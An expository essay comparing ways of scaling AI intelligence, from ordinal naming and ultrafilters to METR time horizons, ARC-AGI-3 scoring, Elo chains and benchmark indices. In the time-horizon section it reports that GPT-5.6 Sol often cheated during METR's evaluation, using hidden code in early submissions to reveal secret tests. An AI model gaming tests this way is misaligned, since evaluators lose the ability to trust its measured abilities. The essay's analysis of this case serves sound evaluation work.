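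To name larger ordinals, an agent must recognise a pattern and then find a way beyond it. Alexander conjectures that each such step takes more intelligence than the last. This is an appealing test of mathematical invention, but a crow and a chess engine would both score zero. Many very intelligent people have never heard of ordinals, so Alexander suggests explaining them before the test starts.

Alexander proves that if agent A knows B's code, and knows that everything B knows is true, then A scores higher than B, because A can use this knowledge to name an ordinal above all of B's. He takes this as a reason to doubt that machines will design ever more intelligent machines, since a designer would presumably know both things about its creation. That presumption looks wrong for current AI, because the developers of a language model have its code but can't establish that everything it would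 assert is true. Alexander also allows an exception for designers who collaborate and keep parts of the code secret from each other.

The score leaves out much of what people mean by intelligence. A programmer may lose every game against a chess engine they wrote, yet they would outrank it because the engine can't name any ordinals.

### Environments as voters

Alexander has also tried to compare agents without scoring them. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* treats each environment as a voter that votes for whichever of two agents earns more total reward in it, or for a tie. The size of the difference doesn't count. Alexander defends this by pointing out that one could multiply all the rewards in an environment by 10,000 without changing anything else about it.

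The votes still need a rule for deciding the winner. Simple majorities can go round in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that with finitely many voters, no rule can meet certain reasonable conditions unless a single voter decides everything. With infinitely many voters there is a way out, called a *free ultrafilter*. It specifies which sets of voters are large enough to win, and it obeys these rules:

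- The empty set loses.
- A winning set still wins if more voters join it.
- For any set of voters, either that set wins or everyone outside it does.
- The voters that two winning sets have in common also form a winning set.
- No single voter can win alone.

These rules prevent circular rankings. If A beats B in one winning set of environments and B beats C in another, then A beats C in every environment the two sets share, and those shared environments also form a winning set. The rules therefore place all agents in a single order, where for any two agents, either one is more intelligent or they are equal.

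This order has serious drawbacks. Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist, but also that nobody can exhibit one, so no tester can look up the ranking. The rules also imply that a finite set of voters never wins, so even if a million tests all favored the same agent, the remaining environments alone would decide the ranking.

The choice of ultrafilter can also reverse the ranking. If agent A does better in all the even-numbered environments and agent B in all the odd-numbered ones, some ultrafilters rank A first and others rank B first. Alexander considers this an advantage, because different ultrafilters may represent different types of intelligence. But then a ranking based on one ultrafilter hides the disagreement between those types, which the big-O classes leave visible.

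Suppose a program plays like a chess engine whenever its first observation shows a chessboard, and otherwise acts like a language model. One of Alexander's theorems implies that every ultrafilter ranks this program exactly equal to either the engine or the language model, even though most people would call it more capable than either. This is because either the chess environments or all the others form a winning set, and in that set the program does exactly what one of its parts would do.

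Alexander and Hibbard use the same device to give every growth rate its own number from the hyperreals, a number system that includes infinite values, so 2^n and 3^n are no longer lumped together. But a set of hyperreals generally has no natural upper bound to serve as a predictor's score, so predictors again fall into nested classes. The surreal numbers, a still larger system, supply such a bound and therefore a single score. But this requires choosing an ultrafilter, which nobody can construct explicitly, and one of many equally arbitrary ways to fit the hyperreals into the surreals.

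## Scales built from how hard tasks are for people

A tester can also build a scale from the tasks rather than the test-takers. If every task has a fixed difficulty, a mind's score is the difficulty at which it starts to fail, and that score doesn't change when stronger minds appear. The item response model estimates difficulty from the answers of whoever took the test. Several recent methods instead base difficulty on people, using the abilities a task demands, the share of people who can do it, the time it takes them or the number of moves they need.

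### Eighteen kinds of demand

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) introduced ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a set of 18 scales that includes attention, comprehension, metacognition, several kinds of knowledge, and volume (roughly how long the task is). Each scale has a written rubric describing what a task at each level requires. Level 0 means the task makes almost no demand of that kind, and "5+" covers everything beyond the highest level the rubric describes.

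A language model reads each task and assigns the levels without access to any AI system's results. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the first version has 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, with 18 levels for each question, or 289,944 labels in all.

Suppose a model fails a question about a rare drug that requires level 4 medical knowledge but only level 1 reasoning. That single failure is weak evidence about the model's medical knowledge. If the model solves most questions up to level 3 for medical knowledge but few at level 4, and those questions demand little of other abilities, its medical knowledge is probably between levels 3 and 4. Repeating this for every scale gives a *capability profile*, a separate score for each ability.

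These are criterion-referenced scores, and Zhou and colleagues say that progress in AI doesn't saturate the demand levels. The levels also show what a benchmark measures. For example, a supposed reasoning test may demand mostly knowledge. Zhou and colleagues used the levels, along with a level for how hard an answer is to guess, to predict whether a model would succeed on new questions, including some from unfamiliar benchmarks. They report high predictive power, which is good evidence that the levels capture something real about difficulty. But a scale can predict well even if its steps are unequal, and the size of a step could also differ among the 18 scales.

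A later account of ADeLe describes the levels as ratio scales on which doubling the demand halves the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Taken literally, this can't be right, because someone who starts with a better than even chance of success would never drop below 50%, however hard the task became. For example, an 88% chance at level 1 means log-odds of 2, which would fall to 1 at level 2 and 0.5 at level 4, giving chances of 73% and 62%.

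### Calibrating the levels against the world's population

That account comes from Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, who also tried to give all the scales a common unit. If a share p of the world's population would succeed at a task, its level is

L = −log_B(p)

where B is the base. With base 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a thousand can do is at level 3. The original ADeLe used base 10 as a rule of thumb for every scale. Romero and colleagues wanted to check whether the levels in the rubrics really correspond to tenfold drops in the number of people who succeed.

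Romero and colleagues collected questions for which human success rates were public. These came from the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, a set of reasoning questions called ICAR, a 13-question test from the health study UK Biobank, and ReliabilityBench, a set of 401 questions for testing AI. None of these sources tested a sample of the whole world, so they used language models to estimate the success rate for humanity. A model received each question, a description of the people who had answered it and their success rate, then allowed for differences in age, schooling, health and language.

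To check such estimates, they gave the models the success rate of a subgroup, such as younger participants, and asked for the rate in the full sample, which was known. On ICAR, the models' average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup. On TIMSS, the models' errors were 12 to 16 points, and their estimates correlated less closely with the true rates (about 0.5 to 0.7) than the unadjusted subgroup rates did (about 0.83).

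This check is easier than the real task, because each subgroup was part of the sample whose rate the models had to estimate. Nobody has the true world rates to check the final estimates against. Small errors also matter far more for hard questions. Overestimating the share by 3 percentage points lowers the level by about 0.03 when the true share is 50%, but from 3 to 1.5 when it is 0.1%.

Romero and colleagues then compared the rubric levels with the levels implied by the estimated shares. For each ability, they kept only questions that demanded no other ability at a higher level, averaged the implied levels at each rubric level, and fitted a straight line through at most five averages. The line's slope gives the base. A slope of 1 means base 10, a steeper slope means a larger base, and a slope of 0 means base 1.

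The table shows their fitted bases and what each would imply for 8 billion people if everyone succeeded at level 0.

| Demand | Base | People who could do a level 5 task | Level at which one person is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 240 | 6.6 |
| Attention | 17 | 5,600 | 8.0 |
| Original assumption for every scale | 10 | 80,000 | 9.9 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 590,000 | 12.0 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 2.3 million | 14.0 |
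| Comprehension, spatial reasoning | about 1 | nearly everyone | no such level |

The difference between 32 and 5.1 means that a step on the volume scale is larger than a step on the knowledge scale, but a tester can convert between them, as with inches and centimetres. Without that conversion, a model at level 4 on both scales would look equally strong in volume and knowledge, even though far fewer people could match it on volume.

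A base near 1 is much worse, because tasks at level 4 are then about as hard for people as tasks at level 1, and the level doesn't predict how many people would succeed. The formula also fails at a base of exactly 1, because a logarithm to base 1 doesn't exist. For social cognition, the fitted line sloped downwards, which would mean that more people succeed at the supposedly harder tasks. Romero and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of questions at levels 3 and 4, which is plausible but means that they haven't calibrated that scale. For comprehension and spatial reasoning, they suggest moving some of the existing levels down and writing harder questions for levels 4 and 5.

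So the claim of a common unit is true, at best, for some of the abilities. Even for those, the unit is rarity among people, as it is for IQ. If two tasks that test different abilities are both at level 3, equally few people can do them, but this doesn't show that the tasks require equal amounts of those abilities.

Romero and colleagues deny that it is circular to measure with a unit taken from people, since one could take the average human foot as a unit of length and use it to measure other things. The comparison is helpful, but people can lay a foot-long ruler end to end to measure something far longer than any foot, while a scale of human rarity, like IQ, ends where only one person can do the task. With base 10 this happens at level 9.9, and a task that nobody can do has p = 0 and no finite level.

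The scale also runs out at the bottom, because any task that everyone can do is at level 0.

### The time horizon

Tasks that take people longer are usually harder, so time can serve as a familiar measure of difficulty. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research non-profit, defined an AI system's *time horizon* as the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. They estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

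The current version has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) The professionals don't know the project beforehand, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. Each AI system tries each task six times.

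METR fits a curve to the results:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the human time, α reflects the system's ability, and β is how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. This is the item response model with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The 50% horizon is the time where the right-hand side is zero, which is 2^(α/β). For example, if α = 4.2, β = 0.6 and t is in minutes, the 50% horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. The same system would succeed 65% of the time on 64-minute tasks and 35% of the time on 256-minute tasks, and its 80% horizon would be 26 minutes.

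A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a system can work alone. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Tasks that take people the same time can also differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI system, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

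Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems and compared it with how long the task takes people. The two are closely related overall, but difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Minutes form a ratio scale for the length of a task, but this result shows that equal multiples of the horizon aren't equal steps in ability.

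They also found that 29% of the human times were expert estimates, because METR had no valid measurement for those tasks. When they plotted the systems' estimated abilities without converting them back into human time, the result was almost identical to METR's chart after rescaling. METR's method may therefore measure general ability at these tasks well, even where the times it gives in minutes are inaccurate.

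Outside software, the time a task takes people can be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a common measure for very different tasks, but notes that AI systems can quickly do some things that would take people extremely long. AI systems can also fail at tasks that people finish quickly. People who solved an ARC-AGI-3 game took a median of about eight minutes. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2% on these games, although the older GPT-5 had a horizon of over two hours on software tasks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

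A model's time horizon also depends on how it is allowed to work. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures horizons for models that must answer without written reasoning. Under this rule, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of roughly three minutes on 43 benchmarks.

### Where the time horizon stops

METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, and the longest take about 30 hours. If a system solves nearly everything shorter, its horizon depends on a handful of tasks and on the assumption that the curve keeps the same shape beyond them. Running each task six times helps less than it would if the attempts were independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a system's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% under independence.

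METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how fragile the estimates become. The model often cheated, for example by making early submissions with hidden code that revealed the secret tests it had to pass. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, the usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
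| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is nearly six years of full-time work, but the longest task in the test takes only about 30 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Each rule also measures something different. Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with software skills when it may only have found a flaw in the test. Discarding the attempts is less neutral than it seems, because it left METR with no data for several long tasks, which were the ones it needed.

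Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but METR would have to pay skilled people to spend weeks on each one. Nguyen and Fithian add that there is no reason to assume difficulty will keep rising with human time in the same way. If tasks that take people one to three months were about equally hard for AI systems, a small improvement could raise the horizon from one month to three.

### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

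ARC-AGI-3 measures play in its puzzle games by counting actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a coloured square. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that thinking does not count, however much computing time it takes. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives the scoring rule. If the human benchmark for a level is h actions and the AI system needs a actions, its score for the level is

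(h / a)²

If the human benchmark for a level is ten actions, a system that needs 10 scores 100%, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 50 scores 4%. In official runs, ARC Prize stops a system that has used five times the human number without finishing a level, so it scores nothing for that level. The score for a game is a weighted average in which the second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. The final score is the average over all games.

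How an AI scores against a human benchmark depends heavily on which people set it. About ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two people had solved completely. The benchmark for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it (the higher of the two middle values if an even number did), so people who got stuck don't affect it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 public games, or 42%, ended in a complete solution. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of 14 solved another. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is true of people collectively, but a typical person fails many of them.

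Originally the benchmark was the second-best player's number of actions. In April 2026 ARC Prize switched to the median, because an early lucky choice could give one player an unbeatable count. It also raised the maximum for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would no longer spoil an otherwise excellent game. (The printed formula squares the ratio after limiting it to 1.15, which would allow 132%, but the text gives the maximum as 115%.)

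The higher maximum doesn't let a system exceed the human mark overall, because a game's score is capped at the weighted share of levels completed, which is at most 100%. In a game with five levels, a system that gets 115% on the first four needs only 70% on the last to reach 100%, and doing better than that doesn't raise its score. A forum commenter called momom2 objects that this prevents the test from measuring superhuman performance and makes it close to a yes-or-no test of whether a system matches people.

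The results for GPT-6 Astra support the first half of that objection. With the harness that uses OpenAI's memory features, Astra at its maximum reasoning effort needed fewer actions than the human benchmark on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reports that it used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. The formula without limits would give about 430% to a system that saved that much on every level, but the official score for this run was 98.6%. Action counts could distinguish Astra from a more efficient system, but they can't keep falling indefinitely, because every game has a shortest solution and a newcomer needs some actions to discover the rules.

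### Why Astra has two scores

Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, on the same games and under the same scoring rule. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes Astra writes down, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. A player who forgets why a move failed may repeat it, and each repeated move counts against the score.

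Squaring makes small differences in efficiency look large. A system that completed every level but always needed 26% more actions than the human benchmark would score about 63%. A system that matched people on most levels and failed the rest could get the same score, so we can't tell from the total which is closer to Astra's performance. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, though ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions even on games they could solve. This finding suggests that failed levels explain most of the low scores.

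The human testers remembered what they had just tried, so the Provider Adapter seems closer to their situation. ARC Prize now reports both scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, but rejects harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark.

That rule is justified because a score obtained with a harness built around particular games partly measures the people who designed the harness. Before the launch, researchers built harnesses around three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried the harnesses on others. With one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

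### Tasks that no human can do

All these methods need some people to succeed at a task. Romero and colleagues' formula gives no finite level to a task that nobody completes. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded, so a task that nobody completed has no measured length. ARC Prize includes a game only if at least two people have solved it.

Human completion time can't be measured for a task that no human has completed, and AI systems may already be completing such tasks. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. The years mathematicians spent on it give at most a lower limit on the human completion time, and they would give the same limit for a slightly harder problem or for one that no human could ever solve.

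An expert could still guess how long a person would need, as METR's experts already do for some tasks. An expert who has done similar work in 30 hours can reasonably guess 40. But no one has experience that would support a guess of 4,000 years, and the expert would also have to assume that a person who lived that long would eventually succeed. More time may not help if the task requires keeping more in mind at once than any person can.

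ADeLe's rubrics are in a slightly better position, because someone could write a description of level 7 without finding a person who has reached it. But it is hard to show that the step from level 6 to level 7 is as large as the step from 2 to 3. Human success rates can provide a check only for the lower levels, which people can reach, and the comprehension scale failed that check.

Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty estimates come mainly from which AI systems succeed at a task, so with enough strong systems, a tester could extend such a scale to tasks that no human can do. But the scale could be converted into human time only up to the hardest task a person had completed. Beyond that, the numbers would measure only differences in difficulty for machines.

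## Ranking by contest and joining tests into a longer scale

Two machines can compete at a task even when no person can do it. Chess engines that beat every human player can be rated from their games against each other, without human times or success rates, because the rules of chess determine the result. The usual way to turn such results into numbers is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo proposed in 1961.

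### What a rating gap means

If player A has the rating R_A and player B has R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. After each game, A's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is A's actual score. As Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) explain in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, setting K to 16 or 32 gives Elo's original updates. With K = 32, beating an equal opponent earns 16 points, and beating one rated 400 points lower earns about 3.

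This is the item response curve with an opponent in place of the test question. The prediction depends only on the gap between two ratings, so adding 1,000 to everybody's rating doesn't change it. The last column of the table shows how many games it takes, assuming no draws, to estimate each gap as precisely as 100 games would for two equally rated players.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score | Games needed |
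|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 400 | 0.909 | 300 |
| 800 | 0.990 | 2,550 |
| 1,600 | 0.9999 | 250,000 |

At a gap of 1,600 points, the weaker player wins about one game in 10,000. A match of 1,000 games will probably end 1,000 to 0, and would very probably end the same way at a gap of 3,000, so minds that far apart can't be rated by playing each other.

### Chains of opponents

A tester can measure a wide gap between two players by finding others in between. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and so on down to E, the tester can measure each gap separately and add them up. After n games, the typical error (standard error) of one measured gap is about 174/√(np(1 − p)) points, where p is the stronger player's expected score. For a 400-point gap and 100 games, this is about 60.5 points. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard error of the total is the square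 root of the sum of the squared standard errors. Four such gaps therefore cover 1,600 points with a standard error of √4 × 60.5, or about 121 points.

That chain uses 400 games in all. With the same number of games, two links of 800 points would give an error of about 175, because each match would be too one-sided, and eight links of 200 points would give about 163, because each match would be too short. Extending the chain to 16 links of 100 games each covers four times the distance, 6,400 points, but only doubles the error, to about 242.

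This holds only if the errors are independent. If the estimated gap at every link is 20 points too large, the total across 16 links is 320 points too large.

There is good reason to expect such shared errors. Adding up gaps assumes that odds multiply along the chain, so if A beats B at 10 to 1 and B beats C at 10 to 1, A must beat C at 100 to 1. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games don't follow this rule, even when they put the players in a clear order. If A actually beats C at 30 to 1, the order is still A, B, C, but the direct gap is 591 points, while the chain gives 800. Testers can check for this by having players two links apart play each other, though a precise answer at that distance takes a couple of thousand games, and they can't make the same check between the two ends of a long chain.

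### Cycles and copies

Sometimes players have no clear order. Rock, paper and scissors all get the same Elo rating, so the formula predicts an even chance in every match, although paper always beats rock.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared eight Go programs, seven versions of AlphaGo and a program called Zen, and found a cycle among three of them. One of the three was a version of AlphaGo that used a value network, which estimates who is winning. Another was a version that used a policy network, which proposes moves, and the third was Zen.

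| Match | Observed wins | Elo's prediction | Prediction of the extended rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo ratings predict the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. A chain would do even worse here. Head-to-head results put Zen about 70 points above the value version, and the value version about 147 points above the policy version. Adding these gaps places Zen nearly 220 points above the policy version, which beat Zen every time.

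The extended rating in the last column gives each player a pair of numbers (x, y) as well as a rating, and adds x_A·y_B − y_A·x_B to the log-odds that A beats B. If rock, paper and scissors are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 2, this term gives each a 97% chance of beating the next. The extra numbers improve the predictions but don't identify the best player.

*Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) notes that real games tend to mix ordered and cyclic parts, and describes another system that gives each player one score for skill and another for consistency. Cycles probably matter less when players are very far apart, since a beginner won't beat a program that easily beats everyone the beginner loses to. But one match in the Go cycle was completely one-sided, so even a lopsided result doesn't prove that the winner is generally much stronger.

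Elo ratings also depend on who else takes part. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that adding many copies of an agent inflates the rating of any agent that beats it. For example, if one rock, one paper and two scissors players all meet equally often in rock-paper-scissors, rock ends up about 92 points above each scissors player and 183 points above paper, even though paper always beats rock.

Their remedy, Nash averaging, weights the players by how often each should be chosen in a game where two people pick players to compete for them. Adding copies of a player changes nothing, because the copies share that player's weight. They also applied the idea to tasks. When they reweighted the results on a set of Atari video games, humans tied with the best programs of the time. They suggested that AI had therefore not yet surpassed people at those games.

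### Separate pools

If people play only people and engines play only engines, the two pools have separate rating scales, each with its own zero. Adding 500 points to every engine's rating would not change any predicted result. An engine rated 3,600 on one list and a person rated 2,800 on another might therefore be 800 points apart, or 300, or 1,300. Games between people and engines would determine the gap if people won some of them. If the engines won every game, the results would give only a lower limit on the gap.

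A tester could build a chain by weakening the engine, for instance by giving it less computing time, until people sometimes win. In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) similarly proposes using old systems with altered settings as standard opponents. He also wants AI competitions to keep former entrants, so that successive years have players in common. But developers may then build systems that are good at beating those particular opponents.

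He describes an experiment in which the apparent capability range of the same agents changed with their opponents. When 2,000 agents faced 50 different teams, their scores were fairly close together. When the opponents came from the best eight agents, the average score fell and the scores spread out more.

### Judges who can't tell the difference

The rules of chess determine who won, but a contest between two business reports needs a judge. Suppose A's report is better than B's with probability p, and the judge recognises the better report with probability q. The judge will then prefer A's report with probability

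qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

If p is 0.909, the true gap is 400 points. A judge with q = 0.75 prefers A about 70% of the time, which looks like a gap of only 151 points. With this judge, no gap can appear larger than 191 points, however much better A is. If q is 0.5, the judge is guessing and A and B get equal ratings.

A person choosing between two proofs too difficult for them to follow may be close to that last case. The judge might also prefer the more pleasantly written proof, in which case the ratings would measure writing quality. So a contest decided by judges can only rank ability up to a limit that depends on the judges, while chess games can still rank engines as they improve, even if nobody understands the moves.

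The company Artificial Analysis uses AI judges for some of its tests. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the quality of models' analysis and presentation in AA-Briefcase, a test built around business projects that last several weeks. The current version fits the ratings with a statistical model that allows for the quality of the judges. This can correct for a judge that is right 75% of the time, but not for one that is guessing. AA-Briefcase also includes pass-or-fail checks on each piece of work, which are less vulnerable to poor judging because a grader only has to verify one stated requirement at a time.

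### Joining tests through shared questions

Tests with fixed questions can also form chains, and schools have long needed them. A school system may want to follow a child's progress from age eight to fourteen, but a test for eight-year-olds is too easy for fourteen-year-olds. Raw scores from different years' tests can't be compared directly, because 20 right answers on one year's test don't mean the same as 20 on the next. Test designers therefore use *vertical scaling* to put tests for different school years on one scale. *Module 31 Scaling I Overview of Procedures* (2025) is a teaching guide to the designs and methods.

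One common design puts some of the same questions on the tests for neighbouring school grades. Each test first gets its own item response scale, usually with the grade's average ability set to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. Each shared question then has two difficulty values, one on each scale. Here is an invented example for the third and fourth grades.

| Shared question | Difficulty on the third-grade scale | Difficulty on the fourth-grade scale |
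|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Second | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Third | 1.6 | 0.5 |

The questions look easier on the fourth-grade scale because fourth-graders are better at them. All three fit the same conversion:

third-grade value = 1 + 1.2 × fourth-grade value

A fourth-grader with an ability of 2.0 therefore has an ability of 3.4 on the third-grade scale, even if no third-grader reached that level. Repeating the procedure for the fifth grade, the sixth and so on gives one long scale. This procedure is called *linking*, and its errors add up along the chain as they do for Elo ratings.

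Practical work involves many small choices about units. North Carolina's education department, NCDPI, used shared questions to put a new edition of a test on the old edition's scale, but the two editions had used different constants in the curve (1.0 and 1.7). It linked each form of the test separately to avoid assuming that equally able pupils had taken each form. Kim and Lee (2026) discuss whether the scale's units come from the distribution of ability assumed before fitting the curve or from the one that fitting produces. They think this may make little difference in many standard applications but can matter in others.

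Linking depends on a shared question testing ability in the same way for both groups. *Psychometric Approach*, the documentation of a children's assessment, calls this invariant measurement. This is a strong assumption when the groups have different kinds of minds. If fourth-graders had seen one of the three questions in class, its difficulty would no longer fit the conversion, and the tester could drop it. But if a crow and a person found the shared tasks hard in a different order, no conversion would fit, and dropping the mismatched tasks might leave too few for linking.

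### How thermometers got past mercury

Temperature is a familiar analogy for linking, and de Ayala (2022) gives an example in *Appendices A–G for The Theory and Practice of Item Response Theory*. The history of temperature measurement, which the philosopher of science Hasok Chang tells in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), is more instructive than converting between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Mercury freezes at −39°C and boils at 357°C, so a mercury thermometer can't measure the coldest Siberian winter temperatures or the heat of a pottery kiln. It may still give readings outside that range, though. Mercury shrinks as it freezes, so some eighteenth-century thermometers read hundreds of degrees too low when their mercury froze.

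The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured high temperatures by how much small pieces of clay shrank when heated. His clay scale began at red heat, well above the limit of a mercury thermometer, so he used a piece of silver to connect the two. He compared the silver's expansion with the mercury thermometer at ordinary temperatures and with the clay at higher ones. The combined scale put silver's melting point at 4,717°F, or about 2,600°C, while the modern value is 962°C.

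Wedgwood wrongly assumed that silver and clay change size evenly as they get hotter, and the error carried over into every temperature he calculated. Later experimenters measured temperature by the expansion of platinum or air. Their figures were far lower than Wedgwood's and agreed much better with each other.

Chang's rule for extending a scale is that the old and new standards should give consistent results where both apply. Wedgwood tried to meet this condition and still got high temperatures wrong, so overlap alone wasn't enough. Instruments based on other materials exposed his mistake by giving different readings at the same high temperatures. By the same reasoning, several unrelated tests that give consistent results for a very strong AI system are better evidence than one long chain of similar tests. Physicists also developed a theory that defined the unit of temperature without reference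 to any particular material, but researchers have not agreed on such a theory for intelligence.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark, like a mercury thermometer, covers only a limited range. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to reach their ceilings within one to three years. Its Capabilities Index joins many benchmarks into a longer scale, using models tested on several of them to link them.

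Epoch AI gives each benchmark an item response curve, which predicts a model's score on the whole benchmark instead of its chance of solving one question. It fits the curves and the models' capabilities together from all the results, so nobody has to decide by hand which benchmarks are hard. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a capability score.

Two models show how tests can be joined into one scale. On a private set of FrontierMath problems, GPT-5 nano at high reasoning effort scored 8%, and GPT-5 mini at medium effort scored 19%. Their capability scores are 138.8 and 142.0. A curve through these two points would reach 50% at a capability score of about 147. GPT-5 mini also scored 78% on a mock version of a school mathematics contest, so that contest belongs lower on the same scale. Because GPT-5 mini took both tests, a weaker model that scores nothing on FrontierMath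 can still be placed on the scale using its contest score. The real curves use many more results, so they needn't pass through any single point.

The index has no maximum. As with any item response scale, the fit does not determine the index's zero or unit, so Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, much as Celsius sets the freezing point of water to 0 and the boiling point to 100.

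Epoch describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. As with other item response scales, this holds only if one accepts the assumed curve relating ability to the chance of success. Epoch does not claim that other quantities rise in proportion to the score. When the index launched, for example, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon.

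An old model's score on the joined scale can change even when nobody has tested the model again. Suppose two old models scored 50% and 73% on one benchmark. If the curve's discrimination a is 0.3, they are 3.3 points apart on the scale. If results from newer models lead to a revised value of 0.25, the gap grows to 4 points. Experimenters made the same kind of correction when better instruments changed the accepted melting point of silver. Because of these revisions, one shouldn't compare a score from this year's table with one from last year's.

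Problems with the benchmarks also affect the index. Developers may report only their best results, which Epoch tries to offset with its own tests and independent leaderboards. They may also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more, which would make the gap to the best proprietary models look smaller than it is. A model that is excellent in one field can also get a low overall score. Epoch leaves out contests with Elo ratings because its method needs scores between 0 and 1.

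### Why GPT-6 Astra has both 61 and 53

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, by contrast, is a weighted average of test scores, so it is easy to calculate but has no fixed unit. The Stanford text *AI Measurement Science* aptly criticizes leaderboards for offering "scores without scales". When the company replaces a test with a harder one, every model's score can fall.

GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the index and 53 on version 4.3, although the model didn't change. Between those versions, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, because the best models had reached its ceiling. It added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long documents on which Astra scored 33.2%. Replacing a test with a 10% weight on which a model scores 95% with one on which it scores 33% would lower the model's total by about 6 points.

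The changes also altered the gaps between models. At launch, OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reported that Astra performed about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra led by 4 points on version 4.2 and, according to *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), by 6 points on version 4.3. Version 4.3 introduced a harder test of work in a computer terminal, on which Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 19.2 percentage points. The test has a weight of 10%, so it accounts for 1.9 points of the lead.

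Old scores can't be converted into new ones here, as they could be for the third and fourth grades. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on version 4.1.1, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and 51 on version 4.3. Astra scored 61 and 53. Because the two models changed places, no conversion that preserves order can fit both. Scores on the two versions depend on different mixtures of abilities, so the versions aren't parts of the same scale.

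A difference of two points is small. The main changes in version 4.1.1 were different AI graders and a different edition of one test. These changes moved most models' scores by less than a point but raised one by 2.7. Small leads on the index may therefore depend partly on which AI grades the answers.

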